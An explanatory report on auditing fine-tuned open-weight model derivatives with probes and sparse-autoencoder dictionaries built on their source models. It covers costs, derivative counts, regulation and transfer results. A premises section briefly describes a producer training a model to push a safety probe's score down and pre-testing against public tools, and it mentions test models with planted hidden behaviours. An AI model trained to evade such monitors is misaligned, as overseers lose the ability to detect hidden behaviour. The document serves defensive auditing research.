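# Auditing fine-tuned models with interpretability tools built once on their base model

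## Open-weight models, fine-tuned derivatives and the tools that read them

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights, while others keep them on their own servers and let customers send text and receive text back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as open-weight when anyone can download its weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) also requires the tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. The second definition is more useful for auditing,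 because an auditor has to run a model to examine its workings.

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them and publish the altered copy. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, sometimes along with its answers, can help check these copies for harmful or hidden behaviour, but fitting new tools to every copy is expensive. An auditor could instead build the tools once, on the original model, and apply them to the altered copies. Whether this works depends on how the copy was made and what each tool measures.

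### How derivatives are made

A base model is a pretrained model before any instruction tuning or other fine-tuning. A derivative is a model made from an existing one. Most public derivatives are on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected records of 1.86 million models on the platform and drew family trees from them. One tree starts from IBM's language model granite-3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these were made directly from IBM's model. The other 128 were made from other derivatives, so an auditor who inspects one of them is examining the successive work of several developers.

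The simplest way to make a derivative is full fine-tuning, where training continues on new examples and may adjust every weight. Developers use it for instruction tuning, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers requests.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 correction needs only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. The file that holds these numbers is called an adapter. A user can load it beside the original model or merge it permanently by computing W + ΔW. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) repeats this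 merge after each stage of training. The low rank limits the form of the change to each matrix, but it does not guarantee that the model's internal states change only a little.

In reinforcement learning the model produces answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely. Makers of chat models commonly apply it after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, according to Mukherjee and colleagues, cited in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

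Distillation trains one model on text that a stronger model wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in which as few as 1,000 such examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used far more, about 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, to fine-tune several Qwen and Llama models. The resulting models' names can mislead, because R1 contributed only training text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, got its initial weights from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so the existing tools worth trying on it are those built for Llama. If a distilled model were instead trained from random weights, it would have no base model.

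Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Passthrough merging, a cruder method, copies whole layers from each parent without averaging. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) used it to join layers of the Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 base models to layers of their respective chat versions, with the input embeddings from one parent and the output head from the other.

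Quantisation stores each weight at lower precision, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, to save memory. Developers often combine it with the other methods. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes QLoRA as training adapters on top of a frozen 4-bit model. Converting such a model to higher precision, merging an adapter and quantising it again introduces rounding errors. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, each cycle introduced a relative error of roughly 0.1% to 0.3%.

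### What an inherited tool needs from a derivative

A tool built on one model requires vectors of a certain length, from a certain layer, for text tokenized in a certain way. Most kinds of derivative meet these conditions because of how they are made.

| Kind of derivative | What its maker changes | Vector length and layer numbering | Tokeniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Potentially every weight | Same as the parent | Same, unless the maker adds tokens |
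| LoRA adapter, loaded or merged | A low-rank correction to chosen matrices | Same as the parent | Same, unless the maker adds tokens |
| Distillation into an existing model | Potentially every weight of the student | Same as the student's, not the teacher's | The student's, as a rule |
| Merge by averaging | All weights that the parents do not share | Same; the parents must already match | One parent's, or a combination |
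| Passthrough merge | Which parent supplies which layer | Length same; numbering can shift | Usually one parent's |
| Quantisation | Precision of the weights | Same as the parent | Same |

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, defines an update as one that keeps the model's architecture and tokeniser interface, so that layer 12 of the old model corresponds to layer 12 of the new one. New releases from the same developer may not meet this definition. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, had to exclude the update from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 from their experiments because the two models' vectors differ in length. They also left one Mistral release out of their main results because its vocabulary had grown from 32,000 to 32,768 tokens.

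Models with matching shapes can still differ in other ways. Seven of Shire and Kim's eighteen numbered pairs differ in some configuration setting, such as how the model encodes a token's position or the longest text it accepts. Chat models also take their input in a template, which wraps the user's words in fixed markers and sometimes adds a default instruction, and this template may change along with the weights. In three pairs, either the template changed or the new model used one where the old model took raw text, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the template from the effect of the weights.

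On Hugging Face, a model's uploader can fill in an optional field named base_model, which the platform uses to show the model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge of another. The field names the model's parent, which may not be a base model in the strict sense. For example, Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation shows a merge of two "base" models, one of which is mistral-7b-v0.1-layla-v4, whose name suggests it was itself derived from Mistral 7B.

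Research papers also use "base" ambiguously. Duan trained "base-model probes" on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which are both instruction-tuned, whereas Tsatsos started with pretrained models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Duan's experiment concerns changes to a finished chat model, while Tsatsos's concerns the step from a pretrained model to a chat or reasoning model. A reader who assumes "base" means the same thing in both will compare unlike things. "Source model" is a safer term for the checkpoint (the saved weights) on which someone built the tool, whatever training it had already had. An inherited tool is one built on the source model and now used on a derivative.

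### Activations and the residual stream

Inside the model every token becomes a vector of d numbers. The number d, the width, is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. The vector passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in models of this size, and each layer computes an update from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to what was there:

h₁ = h₀ + update₁, h₂ = h₁ + update₂, and so on to the last layer.

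This running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation, and every tool considered here works from activations. Because each layer only adds to the sum, information from an early layer can remain available to later ones, and fine-tuning that changes an early layer can change the activations at every layer after it.

A prompt produces an activation for each token at every layer, so whoever builds a tool must also decide which ones to use. Duan takes the activation of the final token, Tsatsos averages over the last eight, and Shire and Kim average over all tokens of the prompt in one set of experiments and over only the user's message in another. This choice is as much a part of the tool as its weights, so an auditor who applies the tool to a derivative has to repeat it exactly.

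### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from an activation, for example whether a request is harmful. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each coordinate of the activation x by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·x + b.

To find w and b, the probe's builder collects labelled examples (a few hundred are often enough), records the source model's activations on them, and fits a logistic regression, a standard method that pushes the scores of the two classes apart. Before fitting, most builders standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These means and deviations also come from the source model, and a frozen probe keeps them, along with w and b, when it is applied to a derivative.

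If fine-tuning moves an activation from x to x + δ, an inherited probe's score changes by w·δ, so the probe cannot detect a move perpendicular to w. For example, take a model with two coordinates and a probe with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The activation (2, 1) scores 1.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 1. If fine-tuning moves it by (4, −3) to (6, −2), a distance of 5, the score is 3.6 − 1.6 − 1 = 1, the same as before. A move of length 1 in the direction of w would have doubled the score to 2.

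In a real model, the probe measures only one direction, w, among thousands. A derivative can therefore differ greatly from its source while the probe still works, which helps reuse. For the same reason, fine-tuning can add something new and dangerous without changing the probe's score.

### Dictionaries

A probe answers a question that somebody thought to ask. A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, is an attempt to list what an activation contains without choosing the question first, and its training needs no labels. It is itself a small network in two parts. The encoder turns an activation x of length d into a much longer list of m numbers,

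f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space. A feature is one such direction together with the pattern of inputs that activates it, and the corresponding entry of f is its strength on the input at hand. Training adjusts both parts to make the following sum small, on average over a large body of text:

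‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its size, with a weight λ that the builder sets, and it drives most entries of f to zero. The builder normally fixes the length of the directions, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the directions to compensate. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features.

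The result is a short sum for each activation, for example the constant b_dec plus 3 times feature 17, plus 1.5 times feature 402, plus a remainder. The features have no built-in labels, so people or another language model look at the texts on which feature 17 is strongest and describe what those texts have in common. That description is an interpretation, and it depends on how the source model behaved.

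The remainder, x − x̂, is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild, called the reconstruction error. Researchers measure its size directly, or they replace x with x̂ inside the running model and check how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remains. Tsatsos describes the second measure as standard; a score of 100% means that the substitution does not reduce this ability. When a dictionary is applied to a derivative, anything new in the activations can end up in the reconstruction error, or the encoder can attribute it to nearby old features, which makes the decomposition look complete when it is wrong.

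### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

An auditor can turn a probe's score into an alarm by picking a threshold T and flagging every prompt that scores T or more. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the alarm flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags. These two rates make up the operating point. The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

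Suppose ten harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12, and five harmful ones score 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15. The harmful prompt scores higher in 48 of the 50 possible harmful-harmless pairs, all except 10 against 12 and 11 against 12, so the AUC is 48/50 = 0.96. An auditor who can accept one false alarm per ten harmless prompts sets the threshold T at 12, which catches three of the five harmful prompts. Suppose fine-tuning then raises or lowers every score by 4 while T stays at 12.

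| | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 0.96 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Derivative, all scores 4 higher | 0.96 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Derivative, all scores 4 lower | 0.96 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

The ranking is the same in every row, but in the last row no prompt triggers the alarm. Shire and Kim point out that, in general, a uniform shift moves prompts across the threshold without changing the AUC. Real thresholds are stricter than the one in the example. If T is set on 1,000 harmless prompts with a target false-positive rate of 1%, it sits near the tenth-highest score, so a handful of unusual prompts determine its value.

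### What open weights give an auditor

All these tools need activations, which open weights provide and an ordinary commercial interface, or API, does not. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor only send inputs and study outputs, from white-box access, which covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Many levels of access fall between these. Some APIs, for example, return the probabilities of the words they produce, but Michaelov and colleagues knew of no closed model whose provider supplies internal states. A provider can also change a hosted model without notice, whereas a downloaded copy stays fixed, so another auditor can repeat the measurement on it.

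Whether an outside auditor can examine a model's internals depends on the access its developer grants as well as on whether the weights are public. A company can fine-tune an open-weight model and offer the result only through an API, so an outside auditor can read the source model but not the derivative. A closed developer could grant what Casper, Ezell and colleagues call de facto white-box access, which lets an auditor run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its parameters.

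Publishing a model's weights does not disclose its training data, its training methods or the developer's own test results, which the same scheme classes separately as outside-the-box access. An auditor who downloads a derivative will often have all its weights but no record of what its maker trained it to do. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

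## Why auditors would reuse tools, and what the argument assumes

The main reason to reuse a base model's tools is to save money. Popular open-weight models have thousands of derivatives each, many of them made by people with no budget for an audit. Building a full set of dictionaries for one model can take a noticeable fraction of the compute used to train the model.

### How many derivatives there are

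People modify Alibaba's Qwen models more than any other family. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its August report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day from January through July, according to the same report. Alibaba's own figure is more than 300,000, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

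These totals depend on which models are counted. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) identifies derivatives by the base_model field and excludes models with five or fewer lifetime downloads, as well as copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Even under these stricter rules, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. An auditor who could build tools for only one model family would now choose Qwen.

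*hf derivatives monthly*, an undated dataset on the platform, sorts derivatives by kind.

| Maker of the original models | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantised | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 (70%) | 28,908 (21%) | 9,564 (7%) | 1,761 (1%) |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 (52%) | 32,433 (43%) | 3,187 (4%) | 218 (under 1%) |
| Meta | 38,818 | 13,225 (34%) | 21,056 (54%) | 3,597 (9%) | 940 (2%) |

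The proportions are rough. The dataset shows no merges for any organisation, so its compiler probably missed them or put them in another category. The dataset also includes image models. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, ranks third with 38,823 derivatives, nearly all adapters, and some of the Qwen adapters may also belong to Alibaba's image models.

An auditor builds a tool on one checkpoint, so the relevant count is the number of derivatives per source model. Qwen's 134,553 derivatives come from 271 models, an average of just under 500 each. Popular checkpoints have many more. The model tree for githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT* lists 2,625 fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the tree for basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* lists 2,831 fine-tunes, apparently of Meta's model of the same name.

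Those two pages also show how little an auditor can learn from the platform's labels. The githubear model has an empty description, and its published weights contain 333,000 parameters, compared with roughly 7 billion in the parent. The platform counts the basecompute model as a fine-tune, but its maker describes it only as a conversion of Meta's model to 4-bit and 8-bit files for Apple computers.

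Most derivatives have little effect on the public. Hugging Face reports that about half of the models on its platform have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. An auditor could therefore begin with the most popular models, but download counts are an imperfect measure of use. A company can download a model once and then run it for all its customers from its own servers, as Lambert and Brand point out.

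### What a dictionary suite costs

The best public figures on the resources needed to train dictionaries come from Google DeepMind, which has built them for two generations of its open-weight Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes the suite for Gemma 2, which covers every layer and sublayer of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity, and the team trained each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Together they contain more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

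The work took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and the saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes of disk. Google DeepMind (2024) also gave the compute as about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two figures are consistent, since training GPT-3 took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, a fifth of which is about 6 × 10²², and 15% of a standard estimate for Gemma 2 9B is nearly the same.

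The next suite, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To build it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the previous suite, and trained over 1 trillion parameters. According to the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), part of the difficulty came from dictionaries that cover several layers at once, because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers.

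Google DeepMind also published separate sets of dictionaries for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each of the five Gemma 3 sizes. Its researchers evidently saw some value in new dictionaries even for the most ordinary kind of derivative. This does not show that the pretrained models' dictionaries would have failed on the tuned models, since anyone studying what instruction tuning changes would want both sets. But few auditors could build new dictionaries for one derivative, let alone for 2,800.

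### The arithmetic for a thousand derivatives

Many audits would need far less than a suite of dictionaries. Suppose an auditor wants one dictionary, at one middle layer, for each of a thousand derivatives. Training a new dictionary for each derivative, at 800 million tokens apiece, would take 800 billion tokens. Training one dictionary on the source model and adjusting it on 5 million tokens from each derivative would take 800 million + 1,000 × 5 million = 5.8 billion. The 800 million and 5 million figures come from an experiment on Mistral 7B, in which a dictionary adjusted this way performed about as well as a new one.

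| Derivatives | Tokens for new dictionaries | Tokens for one dictionary plus adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 billion | 0.805 billion |
| 10 | 8 billion | 0.85 billion |
| 100 | 80 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 1,000 | 800 billion | 5.8 billion |

With one derivative, reusing the source dictionary saves tokens only if it already exists. With a thousand derivatives, reuse cuts the number of tokens needed by a factor of 138, and this factor approaches 800/5 = 160 as the number of derivatives grows. An auditor who applied the source dictionary without adjusting it would need only the 800 million tokens used to train it.

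The storage needed for activations falls in the same proportion. In a model of width 4,096, an activation at 16 bits per number takes 8,192 bytes, so 800 million activations take 6.6 terabytes and 5 million take 41 gigabytes. Gemma Scope used 4 to 16 billion tokens per dictionary, so training a thousand new dictionaries at that scale would take 4 to 16 trillion tokens. Adjusting existing dictionaries could save more tokens there, but the Mistral experiment does not show that 5 million tokens would be enough to adjust dictionaries trained on so much more text.

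Token counts also leave out the work of interpreting features. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) argue that with present tools, each new model needs a new dictionary, and someone has to work out from scratch what its features mean. They propose a "reference atlas", a dictionary of 65,536 features that they train jointly on several models and interpret once. A thousand separate dictionaries of that size would have about 65 million features to interpret. To audit another model, they fit only a linear map from the atlas's features to that model's activations.

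Wu and Che's proposal is more ambitious than reuse on derivatives, because their new model may come from a different developer, but this reduces accuracy. One of their atlases, trained on four models, left between 31% and 41% of the variance in those models' activations unexplained. When they attached it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the four, it left 73% unexplained. A derivative starts from its source model's weights, so there is reason to expect a better fit.

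Little of this applies to probes. A linear probe for a model of width 4,096 has only 4,097 parameters, so an auditor can run the labelled prompts through the derivative and fit a new probe in minutes. The same labelled prompts work for every derivative when the label depends only on the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. Reusing a probe does save work when the label depends on what the model does, such as whether its answer was a lie, because someone would otherwise have to collect and judge new answers for each derivative.

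### Who has to audit a derivative

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which others can build into their products. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much that was, the guidelines substitute 10²³ operations, which is the Commission's indicative threshold for calling a model general-purpose, and the criterion becomes a third of that.

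Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold, which for Llama-3.1-8B would be about 5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's distillation into that model was large for a public derivative, but even at 10,000 tokens per sample, one pass over its 800,000 samples is 8 billion tokens. Meta pretrained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, and compute for a given model is roughly proportional to tokens, so the fine-tuning took about 0.05% as much compute as pretraining. A dictionary suite that used 15% as much compute as the original training, as Gemma Scope did for Gemma 2 9B, would take about 300 times as much compute as this fine-tuning.

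A modifier who did exceed the threshold would have duties only for the modification, mainly to document the change and the new training data. The Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing only for models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. Suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, have separate duties, regardless of how little compute was used to adapt the model inside. A company that builds a downloaded derivative into such a product may therefore have to test it even though the derivative's maker does not.

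Two American state measures deal with audits more directly. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors, which does not by itself require a fine-tuner to hire an auditor. Illinois's SB 315 contains audit duties, but whether they apply to a small fine-tuner depends on how the measure defines a developer. Any substantial minimum for training compute or revenue would exclude nearly everyone who uploads an adapter.

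For most derivatives, the likely auditor is someone who has a reason to check the model but no clear legal duty to do so. It might be a company about to offer the model to customers, a platform that hosts it or a public body that samples models in circulation. The model's makers often can't help. Hugging Face reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that individuals and small groups mostly quantise, adapt and redistribute other people's models.

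### Six premises

An auditor who treats an inherited tool's result as evidence about a derivative relies on six premises.

1. The dictionary still describes the derivative. It has to rebuild the derivative's activations about as well as it rebuilt the source model's, and each feature has to respond to the same kind of input as before. Wu and Che assume that what activates a feature and what it means stay the same when a new model arrives. For derivatives that is a claim to test. If reconstruction gets worse, the auditor can see it without any labels, because the error rises. A change of meaning is harder to notice. Suppose a feature that once marked refusals now responds to any formal reply. The reconstruction may be as good as ever, but the auditor will read refusals into ordinary letters.

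2. The probe still separates the cases. Prompts with the property must still tend to score above prompts without it. If they do not, no choice of threshold will help, and a clean result is worthless because a dangerous derivative would have produced it too. This premise can hold when the dictionary fails. It can also fail when the dictionary's average error looks normal, if fine-tuning has disturbed the one direction that the probe uses. To find out, the auditor needs labelled examples and has to run them through the derivative.

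3. The threshold still holds. If fine-tuning shifts the scores, the alarm rate changes even when the AUC does not. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms, and a rise to 5% means 50,000. A fall in the scores does more damage, because the alarms stop and nothing draws attention to the fact. Of all the possible failures this is the cheapest to repair. The auditor records scores for harmless prompts on the derivative and sets a new threshold. But that has to happen for each derivative, so the tool no longer transfers unchanged.

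4. The tool can express what fine-tuning added. The first three premises concern properties that the source model already had, and all of them can be true of a derivative with a dangerous new habit. One of the behaviours that Wu and Che planted in their test models was promotion of a fictional dessert brand. An old dictionary might have one feature for desserts and another for advertising, and an auditor who saw both active during a question about tax law would have a lead. A probe for harmful requests would give none.

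Average reconstruction error barely rises when the dictionary misses a rare new behaviour. If the dictionary fails to rebuild 20% of an ordinary activation and all of an activation that carries the new behaviour, and the behaviour occurs at one token in 10,000, the average error rises from 20% to 20.008%. Wu and Che respond by training a second dictionary on what the atlas leaves out. Its features come without descriptions, so somebody has to interpret them afresh for each model, and reusing the atlas saves less work.

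5. The producer did not act to defeat the tool. Someone who fine-tunes a model for customer service has no reason to care how a probe scores it. Someone with a behaviour to hide could include the probe's score in the training objective and push it down. If this premise is false, good results on ordinary derivatives lose most of their value as evidence, because nobody chose those models' weights for their effect on the tool. The economics of reuse make the problem worse. The cheapest arrangement for auditors is a public suite that everyone shares, as Gemma Scope is, and a producer can download the same files and test a derivative against them before release.

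6. Checking all this costs less than rebuilding. If it does not, reuse may still be accurate but there is no reason to do it. Let C be the cost of building a tool, a the cost of adjusting it to one derivative, v the cost of checking an inherited tool and v₀ the cost of checking a new one, which also needs some validation. For N derivatives, reuse is cheaper when

   C + N(a + v) < N(C + v₀), or equivalently v − v₀ < C(1 − 1/N) − a.

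With the dictionary figures above and N = 1,000, the right-hand side is 799.2 million − 5 million, or about 794 million tokens. An auditor could use almost as many tokens on extra checks for each derivative as a new dictionary would require, and reuse would still take fewer tokens in total.

For probes, C is so small that the same inequality leaves almost no room for savings from reuse. To test whether a frozen probe still works, the auditor needs nearly the same labelled examples as for refitting it, and after collecting them and running the derivative on them, the auditor may as well refit. Inheriting a probe saves money mainly when the auditor can check it on a few derivatives and rely on the result for many others of the same kind. The validation protocol then has to specify how many to check and what counts as the same kind. The platform's labels are not enough to decide what counts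 as the same kind, because they class a format conversion as a fine-tune.

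## Whether a dictionary built on the source model still describes a derivative

Researchers have mostly tested whether a dictionary built on the source model still reconstructs the derivative's activations, and less often whether its features still respond to the same kinds of input. The dictionary kept working on most of the derivatives they examined, with some loss of accuracy. The apparent size of that loss depends on which of two measures they report.

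### Explained variance and loss recovered

Explained variance compares the dictionary's squared error with the natural spread of the activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines it as

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²),

where x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and μ the mean activation. A perfect dictionary scores 100%. One that always returned the mean would score 0, and one with larger errors than that scores below 0.

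Loss recovered is the measure that Tsatsos describes as standard, based on replacing activations with their reconstructions inside the running model. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. Researchers run the model over the same text three times: unchanged, with one layer's activations replaced by their reconstructions, and with those activations set to zero. Then

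loss recovered = (H_zero − H_dict) / (H_zero − H_orig),

where H_orig, H_dict and H_zero are the three losses. A dictionary that does as much harm as deleting the layer's output scores 0. Papers usually add the average number of active features per token, since a dictionary can often reduce its error by using more of them.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

Most later work on this question starts from experiments that Connor Kissane and colleagues published in 2024. They used the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B. For each version, they trained a dictionary on a middle layer of the residual stream, using text from the Pile, a large public collection. They then ran each dictionary on the other version of the same model, over 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile. The chat model's own dictionary is the baseline for how well a newly trained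 dictionary would have done.

| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Active features | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2B IT | Chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| | Base model | 219 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

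On Mistral, the chat model's loss is 1.70. It rises to 1.80 with the base model's dictionary and to 10.37 with the layer's output deleted, so the loss recovered is (10.37 − 1.80)/(10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85%. The chat model's own dictionary scores only 0.16 points higher. The result is worse for explained variance, which falls from 69.2% to 60.9%, so the unexplained part grows by more than a quarter, from 30.8% to 39.1%.

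The two measures disagree partly because of the denominator. The baseline loss of 10.37 is what a model would get by guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary (the natural logarithm of 32,000 is 10.37). Almost any reconstruction looks good against such a poor baseline. A dictionary that raised the loss from 1.70 to 2.57 would still score 90%, even though the model would typically give the correct next token less than half the probability it did before. Kissane and colleagues called the baseline very unrealistic.

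Loss recovered also doesn't measure how well a dictionary preserves information that the later layers don't need to predict the next token of the test text. On Qwen, the base dictionary scores higher on loss recovered than the chat model's own dictionary but explains 17 points less of the variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme case, using control dictionaries whose random directions stayed fixed during training. They explained only 27% or 43% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained dictionary, yet the model's loss was about the same with either kind. A high loss recovered is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary's directions are the ones the model uses.

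The base dictionary failed on both measures for Gemma 2B. Its squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations, and the model's loss rose from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attributed this to the weights, which differed far more between Gemma 2B's base and chat versions than between other base models and their fine-tuned versions. An auditor with both sets of weights can compare them before running any text through the models.

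### Tokens the averages left out

The table excludes tokens whose activation vectors are unusually long, which are fewer than 1% of all tokens. In Mistral-7B Instruct they made up 0.22% of the sample, and nearly all were beginning-of-text markers or line breaks. Dictionaries trained on one model reconstruct these activations very badly in the other. When Kissane and colleagues included these tokens, the base dictionary's explained variance on Mistral fell from 60.9% to 32.2%, and its mean squared error rose more than 500-fold. On Qwen, explained variance fell from 59.2% to −160%. The loss recovered on Mistral fell only slightly, from 98.85% to 98.38%.

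These figures also show that "explained variance" is not always calculated the same way. If Kissane and colleagues had used the formula above, with one average over all tokens, then given the Mistral error rates with the long activations included, any dictionary that handled those activations well would have scored near 100%. They report scores of 65% to 69% for such dictionaries, so they seem to have computed a ratio for each token and averaged the ratios. An auditor should compare scores only when the same code produced them.

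Because ordinary text is also an odd test for a chat model, Kissane and colleagues had Mistral-7B Instruct answer about 50 instructions and tested the dictionaries on the requests and the answers separately. On the answers, the base dictionary explained 49.7% of the variance and the chat model's own dictionary 54.4%. On the requests the gap was wider, at 52.3% against 62.6%. Loss recovered was useless on the requests. The base dictionary scored 104% on Qwen's, meaning that the model predicted the text better with the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation than with the true one. Chat models aren't trained to predict the user's words, so their loss on those words is a poor measure of how well they represent them. An auditor looking for the representation of a harmful request would need to examine the request tokens.

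### Later tests across layers and kinds of derivative

Kissane and colleagues tested one layer per model. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a dictionary suite for Llama-3.1-8B, tested all 32 layers on the instruction-tuned version with real chat histories. Except at the last layer, the dictionaries did not raise the loss much more or use many more features than they did on the base model. At one middle layer, replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions raised the chat model's loss by 0.090, compared with 0.162 for the base model. *Llama Scope* warns against taking this as a better fit, because the chat text may be easier to predict from an imperfectly reconstructed activation.

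*DLM-Scope* (2026) found a similar pattern in Dream-7B, a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The base model's dictionaries did about as well as new ones at five layers of the instruction-tuned version, but worse at the deepest layer. A plausible explanation is that the last layers are closest to the output, which instruction tuning has to change, but none of these experiments establishes the cause.

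For Gemma 2 9B, *Gemma Scope* reports that base dictionaries raised the instruction-tuned model's loss almost as little as dictionaries trained on that model, but compared less favourably on unexplained variance. It attributes this to fine-tuning mostly re-weighting old features while adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. A base dictionary that missed the new features would leave more variance unexplained while barely changing the loss. If this is right, loss recovered is least informative about the features that fine-tuning added.

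Researchers have nevertheless treated the question as settled. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies base dictionaries directly to all 42 layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, on the grounds that Kissane and colleagues showed faithful transfer and *Gemma Scope* confirmed it for this model. That is a fair summary of the loss figures but not of the unexplained variance.

Pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero, gives a cleaner test because the developer is not trying to teach the model anything. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) ran Google's dictionaries on pruned Gemma models. On the original Gemma 3 1B, the dictionaries left 1.1% of the variance unexplained. With half the weights removed, this rose to 2.4% under Wanda, a method that takes the size of the activations into account, and to 7.7% when the pruning removed the smallest weights. On Gemma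 2 2B, removing the smallest weights raised the unexplained share from 26.7% to 53.3%. At the same compression ratio, a dictionary can therefore remain usable or become badly out of date, depending on the pruning method.

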